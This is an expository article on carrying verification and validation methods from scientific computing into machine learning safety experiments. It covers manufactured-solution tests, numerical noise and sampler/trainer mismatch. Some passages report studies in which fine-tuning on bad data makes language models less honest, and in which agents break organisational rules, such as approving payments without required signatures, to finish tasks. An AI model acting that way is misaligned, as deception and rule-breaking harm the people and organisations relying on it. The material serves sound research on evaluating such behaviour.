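# Verification and validation from scientific computing, applied to machine learning safety experiments

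## Verification and validation, and what they refer to in a machine learning experiment

Verification and validation are checks that engineers use to decide how far to trust a computer simulation. They developed in fields such as fluid dynamics and heat transfer, where programs predict how air will flow over a wing or how hot a turbine blade will get. The equations that describe the physical system leave out some of the physics. They also rarely have an exact solution, so the program solves an approximation to them, for example by dividing a metal bar into a hundred cells and treating the temperature within each as uniform. A wrong answer may come from equations that misdescribe the bar, cells that are too large, or a programming mistake, and the output looks equally plausible in each case.

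*Verification of Codes and Calculations* (Roache, 1998) gives the usual summary, taken from Boehm and Blottner: verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Engineers divide verification into two kinds. *Code verification* tests whether a program correctly implements the specified method. The tester runs the program on problems with known answers, often chosen in advance (manufactured solutions), and checks whether the error shrinks as theory predicts. *Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in one particular computed result, such as the temperature at the middle of a bar divided into a given set of cells. Roache stressed that verifying a code does not provide an error estimate for a new problem.

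*Validation* tests whether results agree with the real system well enough for a stated use, so it needs measurements on an actual bar. *Uncertainty quantification* identifies the sources of uncertainty in a result and calculates their combined effect. Here, the sources are the metal's conductivity, which is known only roughly, and the errors introduced by the cells and the equations. These definitions closely follow those in the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* also holds that verification and validation produce a measured difference rather than a yes or a no, and that the intended use determines how large a difference is tolerable.

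The committee defined the difference in terms of the *quantity of interest*, the specific number on which a conclusion or decision depends. A simulation may get the average stress in a machine part nearly right and the maximum stress badly wrong. Someone who wants to know whether the part will crack needs an accurate maximum, and a statement about the accuracy of the model as a whole doesn't show whether they have one.

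Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, puts code verification first, then solution verification, then validation. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, saw no sense in estimating the numerical error of a program whose coding mistakes affect that error. An invented case shows why the order matters. Suppose the exact temperature rise in a bar is 10 degrees, and a programmer has halved the heat source by mistake. With cells of 4, 2 and 1 millimetres, the program returns 5.16, 5.04 and 5.01 degrees. The gap between successive results shrinks by a factor of four each time the cell size halves, as expected for a method whose error is proportional to the square of the cell size, and extrapolation puts the remaining error at 0.01 degrees. The actual error is 4.99 degrees, because the estimate is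 correct only for the wrong equation that the program solves. Comparing the results with a known answer would have exposed the mistake, since the errors would have been 4.84, 4.96 and 4.99 degrees, growing as the cells got smaller.

An engineer also can't allow for such faults by widening the error bars. Roy and Oberkampf (2011) point out in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* that the effect of coding mistakes is extremely hard to estimate, because people generally remove the ones they know about. Comparison with experiment may miss them too. If the engineer tunes the source strength until the program matches a measured bar, the tuned value is twice the true one and the mistake no longer shows in the output. This tuning is calibration, and validation has to use data not already used for calibration (*The Past and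 Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

### Terms from machine learning and statistics

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training is the search for good ones. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An *optimiser* is a rule for updating the weights using the gradient. The simplest is w ← w − ηg, where w is the weights, g is the gradient and η is a chosen step size. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from rewards instead of imitating correct text. It produces an answer or a series of actions, a scoring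 rule assigns a reward, and the optimiser makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

*Activations* are the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends. A *seed* is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Two correct training runs with different seeds end in different weights.

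Finally, a rate measured on a sample has a *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For n independent trials and a true rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 30%, 100 trials give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and 400 trials give 2.3, so halving the error requires four times as many trials. The standard error covers only random variation from sampling. If an agent breaks a rule in 40% of runs and the scoring program misses half the violations, ten thousand runs will give a measured rate near 20% with a standard error of 0.4 points, the same problem as in the heated bar example.

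### Three experiments

The honesty experiment tests whether fine-tuning makes a model less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice. They then ran MASK, a benchmark that compares the model's answer to a plain question, taken as its belief, with its answer under pressure. For instance, the model may have to sell a product it has described as harmful. On one set of MASK questions, the honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 with wrong mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 with bad medical advice.

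Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data. When the bad advice made up 1% of the data, it lowered the honesty of another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 25% relative to the original model and by more than 30% relative to a copy fine-tuned on the ordinary data alone. (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports substantial dishonesty from a share of 1–5%.) Only the comparison with the fine-tuned copy isolates the effect of the bad advice, because the comparison with the original model also includes any effect of fine-tuning itself. An experimenter has to decide which of the two is the quantity of interest.

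Hu and colleagues' results on a second test, DeceptionBench, are less certain. Llama's deception rate was 25.70% with no bad data, 21.11% with 5% bad data, 30.56% with 30%, and 26.70% with 50%. They took the rate at 30% bad data as clear misalignment. The percentages are consistent with about 180 scored answers (55 out of 180 is 30.56%), which gives each rate a standard error of a little over three points. If the answers are independent, the difference between 25.70% and 30.56% has a standard error of about 4.7 points, roughly the size of the difference itself.

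The autoencoder experiment looks for a concept, such as deception, inside a model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to approximate a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, each meant to stand for one concept. For a list of activations x, it computes coefficients f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and the approximation x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where training sets the directions d and the offset b. A common loss is |x − x̂|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …). The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. To find a direction for deception, the experimenter runs the model on texts with and without deceptive statements, picks the direction whose coefficient best separates them, and measures how often it classifies new texts correctly. The loss does not measure whether the directions match concepts.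 Verification could therefore succeed completely while validation failed, because a program without errors could reach a very low loss and still produce no direction for deception.

The rule-breaking experiment comes from *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). They built seven imaginary organisations with staff lists, internal documents and working software, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) can finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one, the finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The *harness* is the software that sets up an evaluation, runs the model in it and scores the result. It counts a violation when logs or server records show a change to the protected item. Across 12 open models, agents broke rules from internal documents in 32.2% of runs.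 The rate rose to 43.6% when the harness included an instruction to complete the task and prompted agents to continue whenever they stopped early.

Even here, the quantity of interest needs care. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tool, so its good record partly reflects a failure to do the job. Results for one kind of rule also can't substitute for results for another. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports rates for GPT-5.4 of 3.5 ± 0.7% for rule violations and 33.0 ± 2.2% for privacy breaches, each given as a mean and spread over three seeds. Lee and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and condition once, so they could not directly measure the spread between repeated runs.

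The parts of a simulation correspond to parts of these experiments roughly as follows.

| | Heated bar | Honesty | Autoencoder | Rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Law of heat conduction | Loss, optimiser and data; definition of the honesty score | Loss for accuracy and sparsity; choice of activations | Written protocol: tasks, rules, definition of a violation |
| Code | Solver | Training and scoring programs | Programs that collect activations and train the autoencoder | Harness |
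| Numerical solution | Temperatures in each cell | Weights from one run, and their score on a finite set of questions | Directions from one run | Outcomes of a finite number of runs |
| Real system | The bar | The model's honesty towards people who rely on it | The model's own computation | Agents at work in actual organisations |
| Quantity of interest | Temperature at the middle | Difference in honesty score between bad and sound training data | Share of fresh texts that one direction classifies correctly | Share of runs with a violation |

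The analogy fits least well in the last column. A solver simulates the bar itself, whereas the harness runs the same model that a company might deploy and simulates only its surroundings. Validating the harness therefore means checking how realistic the imaginary organisations and the tasks set in them are.

### Deduced and induced models

The entries in the top row of the table also differ in what they determine. The law of heat conduction follows from the conservation of energy and a measured property of the metal. Together with the starting conditions, it determines the correct temperature at every point of the bar, whether or not anyone has computed it. A training recipe determines how the weights change at each step, but the experimenter has to run the finished model to find out what it will output to a customer.

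*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes simulation as deductive, because it derives its equations from known laws, and machine learning as inductive, because it infers relationships from data that may not be causal. Conventional software is also deductive. According to *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022), a single wrong output counts as a bug in a conventional program, but people expect a learned model to make occasional mistakes.

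A training program therefore has a specification, consisting of the loss, the optimiser and the data, and a tester can compare the program with it line by line or step by step. The trained model's behaviour has no such specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) gives two reasons: training from data places no explicit conditions on the inputs, and the inputs and outputs are too varied for anyone to write down the desired behaviour in full. This makes one result of the honesty experiment hard to interpret. On the MASK questions about disinformation, training on wrong mathematics did not lower Llama's honesty, although training on the other faulty data did. If a solver showed a bar getting cooler when heated, its programmer would look for a bug. No theory predicts whether training on wrong mathematics should raise or lower honesty, so the odd result could be a bug,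 noise or a real effect.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that the novelty is overstated, since software engineers have always worked with weak and wrong specifications. The rule-breaking experiment partly supports this, because "do not release a payment with one signature" specifies one action exactly enough for a program to score it. But the rule is a demand on the agent and does not follow from its training, so an agent can violate it even if its training program contains no mistakes. Partial specifications like this make a harness testable without making it possible to calculate the model's behaviour beforehand.

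Jakeman and colleagues made 16 recommendations that adapt verification and validation to learned models, specifically networks that learn, improve or speed up simulations of physical systems. Safety testing of language models is outside their scope, and they explicitly separate their notion of trustworthiness from work on AI's social effects and on human behaviour. They also warn that the two fields' terms conflict. In machine learning, cross-validation estimates accuracy on data that resemble the training data, whereas validation in engineering means judging whether a model is acceptable for a particular purpose.

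Jakeman and colleagues' main example is a network that predicts the speed of a Greenland glacier from the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it. The network learned from the output of a conventional ice-sheet simulation, so a tester can compare its predictions with the simulation's on new inputs, and later with measured speeds. There is no comparable simulation for how honest a fine-tuned Llama should be. Even with a simulation to compare against, Jakeman and colleagues found code verification difficult, because for many networks theory gives no rate at which the error should fall, there is no general procedure for enlarging a network as its data grow, and training may get stuck at a poor solution.

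## Testing a code against a manufactured solution

The most demanding test of a conventional solver checks whether its error falls at the predicted rate as the grid cells get smaller. A mathematician can work out this rate in advance. It is called the method's *order of accuracy*, the power of the cell size to which the error is proportional. With an order of two, halving the cell size divides the error by four. Roy ranks this test above three easier ones. In expert judgement, someone experienced decides whether the output looks right. In an error-size test, the tester compares the output with a known answer and decides whether the difference is small enough. A convergence test repeats that comparison on finer and finer grids to check that the difference shrinks towards zero, without checking how fast.

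The easier tests can miss many coding mistakes. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written solvers, grades accuracy by the size of the error. In one of its problems, the reference program has a relative error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ and the pass mark is 10⁻⁶, so a solver could have an error about 860 times as large as the reference's and still pass. That accuracy may be good enough for a user, but a coding mistake could easily account for the difference.

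Engineers often check only that successive results get closer to each other, without comparing them to a known answer. The bar with the halved heat source passed this check even though its answer was wrong by half. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026), language models wrote solvers from a single specification, and among the seven programs that ran, this check did not separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. Checking the rough size of the answer would have caught one of the wrong programs, but it would have missed four of five one-line bugs that the researchers put into a correct program written by Claude Opus 5.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) lists wrong signs, and mistakes in the formula that combines neighbouring grid points, as faults that comparing successive results cannot detect but comparing with a known answer can.

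### Choosing the answer first

Engineers traditionally tested programs against the few problems with known exact solutions, and these tend to be too simple. In one standard case, a fluid fills the gap between two parallel plates and one plate slides. The fluid's speed rises in a straight line from the still plate to the moving one. Friction depends on the second derivative of the speed, which is zero for a straight line, so a program could have the wrong coefficient on its friction term and still match the exact solution.

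In 1984 Roache and Steinberg reversed the procedure by choosing an answer and then working out which problem it solves. Their program contained about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, which Roache thought impossible to check by reading. He writes elsewhere that reading the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for verification.

Roy divides the method into six steps. Here they are for the steady temperature u along a bar of length 1, with both ends held at zero and the physical constants set to 1.

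1. Choose the equation. For the bar it is u″ = f, where f describes the heating.
2. Choose the answer, for example u = sin(πx), which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle.
3. Put the answer into the equation to find the heating that would produce it. Differentiating twice gives f = −π² sin(πx).
4. Run the program with this f on several grids.
5. Subtract the chosen answer from each result to get the error.
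6. Calculate the observed order of accuracy and compare it with the theoretical one.

The bar's equation already has a term f. Many equations have no such term, so the tester has to add one. Roache's example is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow: ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0. Substituting the chosen answer u = A + sin B, where B = x − Ct, into the left-hand side gives Q = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B instead of zero. If the tester adds Q to the right-hand side, the chosen answer becomes an exact solution. For larger systems of equations, algebra software derives the extra terms and writes the code for them.

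The heating doesn't have to be physically achievable, because the test concerns only the mathematics, but the choice of answer still matters. Roy recommends smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, with no derivative equal to zero and no term of the equation much larger than the rest. By that standard sin(πx) is a poor choice, because its second derivative is zero at both ends. Suppose another version of the program fixes the slope at the right-hand end instead of the temperature, and its author used a crude formula for the slope, (last value − previous value)/h, where h is the spacing. The error of this formula is normally proportional to h, but for sin(πx) it is proportional to h², so the test would miss a weakness that an answer such as eˣ would expose.

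### The observed order

The program replaces u″ at each grid point with (left neighbour − 2 × value + right neighbour)/h². A Taylor expansion shows that this equals u″ + (h²/12)u⁗ plus smaller terms, so the method has order 2. For the chosen answer, the largest error should be close to π²h²/12, which is about 0.0082 when the grid spacing h is 0.1.

To measure the order, the tester needs only two grids. If the error is approximately C·hᵖ, dividing the error on the coarse grid, E₂, by the error on the fine grid, E₁, cancels the unknown constant C. What remains is E₂/E₁ = rᵖ, where r is the ratio of the two spacings. Taking logarithms gives

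p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln(r).

A correct program has a maximum error of 0.00827 at a spacing of 0.1 and 0.00206 at a spacing of 0.05. The observed order of accuracy is then p = ln(0.00827/0.00206)/ln 2, which is about 2, as expected.

Now suppose the program has an indexing mistake and at each grid point uses the value of f from the next point. The table compares this program with the correct one.

| Spacing | Correct program: largest error | Order | f one point off: largest error | Order | f one point off: error in the middle | Order |
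|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 | | 0.0917 | | 0.0411 | |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 2.01 | 0.0397 | 1.21 | 0.0103 | 2.00 |
| 0.025 | 0.000514 | 2.00 | 0.0182 | 1.13 | 0.00257 | 2.00 |
| 0.0125 | 0.000129 | 2.00 | 0.00868 | 1.07 | 0.000643 | 2.00 |

The faulty program would probably satisfy an expert. Its temperatures rise and fall smoothly from one end to the other, and on the finest grid the error is at most 0.9% of the peak temperature. The program also passes a convergence test, because the error keeps shrinking as the grid gets finer, but the error shrinks at the wrong rate. Reading f one point off changes its value by an amount proportional to h, which makes the whole program first-order. The observed order starts at 1.21, because higher powers of h still matter on coarse grids, and approaches 1 as the grid gets finer. The *asymptotic range* is the range of spacings small enough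 for the lowest power of h to dominate, and an observed order means little outside it.

The last two columns show how the test can miss a fault. The faulty program appears to be second-order in the middle of the bar because the first-order part of its error is positive in one half, negative in the other, and zero at the centre. A less symmetrical manufactured solution would not have produced this cancellation. An engineer who needed only the temperature at the middle, and so measured the order only there, would have passed the program. Testers therefore usually look at the error over the whole grid, both as a root-mean-square average and as a maximum, which is the stricter test.

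### Evidence that it finds mistakes

In *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004) tested two working fluid-dynamics programs, Premo and Wind. They made up solutions for density, pressure and velocity from sines and cosines, and used five grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, each with half the spacing of the one before. For supersonic flow without friction, the errors in both programs fell by about a factor of four at each refinement, as expected for their second-order methods.

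They also tested slower flow with friction, and set the viscosity to 10 N·s/m², hundreds of thousands of times that of air. This made the friction terms about as large as the others. With a realistic viscosity, a mistake in the friction terms would have had so little effect that only extremely fine grids could have revealed it. The order of accuracy of both programs again approached two, although Premo was too slow on this problem to run on grids larger than 65 × 65 points.

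The method also revealed two mistakes that nobody had planted. In one, setting an unused feature to zero also switched off the correction that made the numerical scheme second-order, and the observed order fell to one. In the other, an option for rotating flow was accidentally active, and the errors no longer followed any power of the grid spacing. Roy and colleagues concluded that they had verified only the options they ran. They had not tested, among other things, uneven and curved grids, changes over time, or viscosity or conductivity that varies from place to place.

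Finding two mistakes doesn't show how many the method misses. To measure that, someone has to know what the mistakes are. Salari and Knupp ran such a test in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000). Knupp secretly put mistakes into a large fluid flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari then tested the altered versions. Roache reports that there were 21 cases, including one in which Knupp had changed nothing. Salari detected all ten of the coding mistakes that would affect accuracy, and several less serious ones. He missed several mistakes that did not affect the order of accuracy, as both men's theory predicted. Some cases involved faults outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the output.

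Catching ten out of ten mistakes is strong but not conclusive evidence. A method that missed a quarter of such mistakes would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, and here one person chose the mistakes for one program. The categories also somewhat favour the method, since a mistake that affects accuracy is almost by definition one that this test can detect. So the result mainly confirms that the theory holds in a full-sized program with many options, where an analyst might expect other errors to hide a small mistake. According to Roache, newcomers usually start with that worry and end up complaining that the test is too sensitive. A first-order formula at a single boundary point can reduce the whole solution to first-order accuracy while barely changing the size of the error.

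A test can show the wrong order even when the code has no mistakes. Roache describes a radiation program that its tester expected to be third-order, based on an earlier one-dimensional analysis. The tester did find coding mistakes, but the overall error in three dimensions was second-order because the analysis did not carry over. Stopping a calculation too early can also cause a false alarm. Many solvers work by repeatedly improving a guess, and the error left when they stop early does not shrink as the grid is refined. Roy recommends keeping that error below a hundredth of the error due to the grid. Roy and colleagues ran their programs until rounding prevented any further improvement.

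When the order is wrong, the tester still has to find the cause. One way is to test the parts separately, as *spectroxide* (2026) does for a program that calculates distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The paper first refines the frequency grid with the time step fixed, and finds the expected second-order behaviour. It then refines the time step with the grid fixed, and finds that one physical process is second-order and another first-order, each matching the method used for it. If both had been refined together, the first-order error in time could have hidden a fault in the frequency grid. The paper also tests the assembled program, to check that joining the parts introduced no new error.

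### What it misses

The most practical obstacle is that the method in this form requires a tester to be able to change the code, or at least to supply the extra source terms and matching boundary values. Roy adds that each option that changes the equations needs new terms. Roache quotes an experienced reviewer who finds the terms difficult to derive and prone to error. Roache accepts that the work is considerable but thinks the method saves effort overall. If a program has 100 combinations of options, for instance, one general manufactured solution could replace ten simplified exact ones and cut the number of grid studies from 1,000 to 100.

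The theory behind the expected order also assumes a smooth solution. A shock wave, where pressure jumps almost instantly, reduces many second-order methods to first order. In 2004 Roy called such cases an open research question. In 2019 Roache cited several extensions for shocks and for boundaries between fluids, all of which need extra care in calculating the source terms. A tester can also test the shock-handling part of a program separately, but only if they know enough about the code to argue that its parts do not interfere with each other.

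Some mistakes change neither the answer nor the order of accuracy, such as those that make a program take ten times as long or crash on difficult inputs. Roache does not count mistakes that affect only speed as failures of verification, though they can make a program more expensive to run.

Other faults do change the answer and still pass the order test. Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan (2019) note in *Rigorous Code Verification* that the test cannot detect a mistake whose error has the same order as the method. If the program for the bar uses the average of f at the two neighbouring points instead of f at the point itself, its largest errors at the two coarsest spacings are 0.0411 and 0.0103. The observed order is still 2.00, but the errors are five times too large. To catch such mistakes, Mousseau and colleagues calculate how large the error should be on a particular grid, as well as how fast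 it should shrink. For the bar, the expected error at a spacing of 0.1 was 0.0082, so the mistake would be obvious.

Finally, the program may correctly solve the wrong equation. The *spectroxide* developers note that the test certifies the numerical treatment of the equations as coded, not their physics. If the equations leave out an important process, the manufactured problem leaves it out too, and the errors still shrink at the right rate.

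Engineers disagree about whether verification is ever finished. Roache compares it to proving a theorem. He argues that once a program has shown the right order of accuracy on a problem that exercises every term, testing it on simpler problems adds almost nothing. Roy and colleagues agree, provided that nobody changes the code afterwards. Others think the evidence builds up gradually. The disagreement matters little in practice for a program under active development, because the program needs to be checked again after each change, and Roache himself recommends manufactured solutions for the routine tests that some groups run every day.

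### Comparing two programs

An easier option is to run a second program on the same problem and compare the answers. This requires no source terms or exact solution. If the answers differ by more than the programs' numerical errors can explain, at least one program is wrong or the two are not solving the same problem. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both programs may contain the same mistake. Roy warns against treating an unverified program as a standard, and notes that new programs are often based, at least loosely, on the algorithms of older ones.

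Even programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code compared the number of times two or more versions of a program failed on the same input with the number expected if their failures were independent. For programs from an earlier experiment with human programmers, 127 shared failures were expected and 1,255 occurred. For AI-written programs, 57 were expected and 424 occurred in Python, while 6 were expected and 424 occurred in Rust. So a tester who asks a language model for a second implementation gets much less evidence than if the two programs failed independently.

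Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, accept that comparing codes can contribute something to code verification, but want better tests to come first. They call its use for validation "improper and dangerous". Two programs can make the same prediction about a physical bar and both be wrong.

### What the test needs

*A comprehensive framework for high-order solver verification* (Navah, 2018) names two ingredients, an exact solution and an order of accuracy. The test also needs a refinement parameter, such as the grid spacing, that the tester can change to reduce the error. The test needs the exact solution to catch the halved heat source in the bar example, and the order of accuracy to catch the program that reads f one point off. Without a refinement parameter, the tester has only a single error and has to decide whether it is small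 enough.

Tests of learned systems rarely have all three of a known answer, a quantity to vary, and an expected rate of improvement. An interpretability researcher can plant a feature in a network and so know what a method should find, but no theorem gives the rate at which the method should improve. Jakeman and colleagues recommend testing learned models on simple manufactured problems while increasing model size and the amount of data, with test data kept separate from training data. They also recommend repeating the training on different samples of data to see how much the error varies. These tests have a known answer and two quantities to vary, but for many networks there is still no expected rate.

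## Measuring numerical noise before looking for bugs

A tester who compares two programs needs to know how much the results of two correct programs can differ. For a conventional solver, the error estimates for each program give a limit. Nobody has such an estimate for a large neural network, and two correct runs often differ slightly even with the same weights, input and seed. The *noise floor* is the size of the differences expected between correct runs. Until the tester measures it, a discrepancy of half a percentage point could be either a bug or numerical noise.

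### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. They round the result of each addition to fit. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. The two orders give different totals, though neither involves a programming mistake.

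Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that is less precise than three decimal digits. After 1, the next number it can store is 1.0078. FP16, another 16-bit format, can store 1.00098 but covers a much smaller range. The 32-bit format FP32 is thousands of times finer than either. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, the two orders the paper tests give identical results.

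A network adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, so these errors arise everywhere. They become visible when the software chooses the model's next *token*, a word or part of a word. At a *temperature* of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be repeatable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' cases, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. A second run of the same model on the same question gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so the software chose "have" instead, and every later token depends on that choice.

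### One question asked a thousand times

Yuan and colleagues blame parallel processing. A graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once, and if it adds each part as soon as it is ready, the order of addition changes from run to run. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that this is the wrong explanation for text generation. The lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. The GPU programs that do this arithmetic, called *kernels*, can add in a fixed order, and those used to generate text generally do.

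The order of addition changes with the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. With many requests, a kernel can give each processor core a whole sum to do. With few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control. Two identical requests can therefore get different answers, although they would get the same answer if the server's entire load were the same.

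Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

*Batch-invariant* kernels fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) all had to be changed. For attention, the new kernel splits a sum into pieces of fixed length instead of a fixed number of pieces, so a sum of 1,000 terms always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

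The fix slowed generation. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The fix also makes results identical only between GPUs of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical results across types by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation, a multiplication and addition with a single rounding.

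### The effect on test scores

Testers mostly care about scores, which often stay the same when a model's wording changes. Yuan and colleagues measured scores at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Models that give shorter answers mostly varied less, probably because they have fewer chances to diverge. FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16.

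Refusals of harmful requests seem steadier. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave three small models the same prompts at different batch sizes. An automatic scorer changed its verdict on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the ordinary ones. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The rest were scorer errors, such as misreading a reworded refusal. This lowered the estimated rate to 0.16%, although that figure rests on one person's judgement. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, so one model's noise floor can't be used for another.

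Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases. With standard kernels, 22 changed verdict again, and with batch-invariant kernels none did. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused those changes, at least for these small models on one type of GPU.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, rounding can affect training as well as add noise to scores. The model has to generate a huge number of answers, so most systems use fast serving software for this (the *sampler*) and separate software to calculate the gradients (the *trainer*). Both load the same weights, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) pointed out that they can still assign very different probabilities to the same token. In extreme cases, the sampler assigned a token a probability of 1 when the trainer assigned it 0.

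The basic update rule assumes that the answers come from exactly the model that the trainer is updating, which is called *on-policy* learning. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, and both answers earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives it 0.51. Each answer changes the log-odds of "yes" in proportion to its reward times a gradient, which is +0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". If the sampler also used 0.50, the average of this product would be 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.5 = 0. With 0.51, it is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01, a small push towards "yes". The learning has unintentionally become *off-policy*, and because the system copies the new weights into the sampler, the push can build up from step to step. Many methods subtract the average reward first, which cancels the push in this example but does not remove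 the bias in general.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, averaged log q − log p over the generated tokens, where q is the sampler's probability for a token and p is the trainer's. With standard software the average was 0.0008 per token, which adds up to 8 over an answer of 10,000 tokens. At that length, the sampler would typically give its own answer e⁸, or about 3,000, times the probability that the trainer gives it.

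An unstable run can have many other causes, such as a badly chosen step size. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of numerical mismatch with VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer bit for bit. With ordinary sampling software, a 30-billion-parameter model's reward on its training problems climbed to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With VeXact and everything else unchanged, it reached 0.753 and stayed stable. Thinking Machines Lab had earlier found the same pattern on a different model. Reward collapsed partway through an uncorrected run, but training went smoothly when the sampler and trainer agreed exactly.

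The usual measure of how far a model has moved during training can miss a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. In another VeXact comparison, this measure stayed close to normal during the first 700 steps, while reward under the ordinary sampler was already falling. The measure compared the trainer's new probabilities with the trainer's old ones, not the sampler's. Engineers need to log the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities directly.

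#### Remedies

One remedy is to multiply each token's update by p/q. In the yes-or-no example, the factors are 0.50/0.51 and 0.50/0.49, and the average push returns to zero. But when q is tiny and p is not, the factor becomes very large, and a few tokens dominate the update. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop version of Yao and colleagues' work, therefore caps the factor. Other methods discard tokens or whole answers on which the programs disagree too much. In the VeXact experiments, combining a cap with discarding the answers that had the worst disagreement gave results close to those of exact agreement.

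Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied the largest disagreements between sampler and trainer in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Rounding explained most of the small differences. The large ones came partly from rounding changing which sub-networks were chosen, so that the sampler and trainer ran different parts of the model. Their method uses a tighter cap when the model is more confident in a token, and it had the best average score of the methods tested on each of their three models.

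Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that such corrections treat a symptom. The corrected update improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users get the model as the sampler computes it. Calculating the correction also adds about 25% to the compute needed for training. They switched both programs from BF16 to FP16, which made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. On 1,460 problems that the model could already solve sometimes, uncorrected BF16 training peaked at 73% or 84% accuracy, depending on the framework, and then collapsed. The best correction in BF16 reached 95%, and FP16 reached 99%. FP16's narrow range could cause overflows in very large models, and many developers are moving to even coarser formats to save money. For those formats, *QaRL* (2026) aligns the training computation with the low-precision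 sampler.

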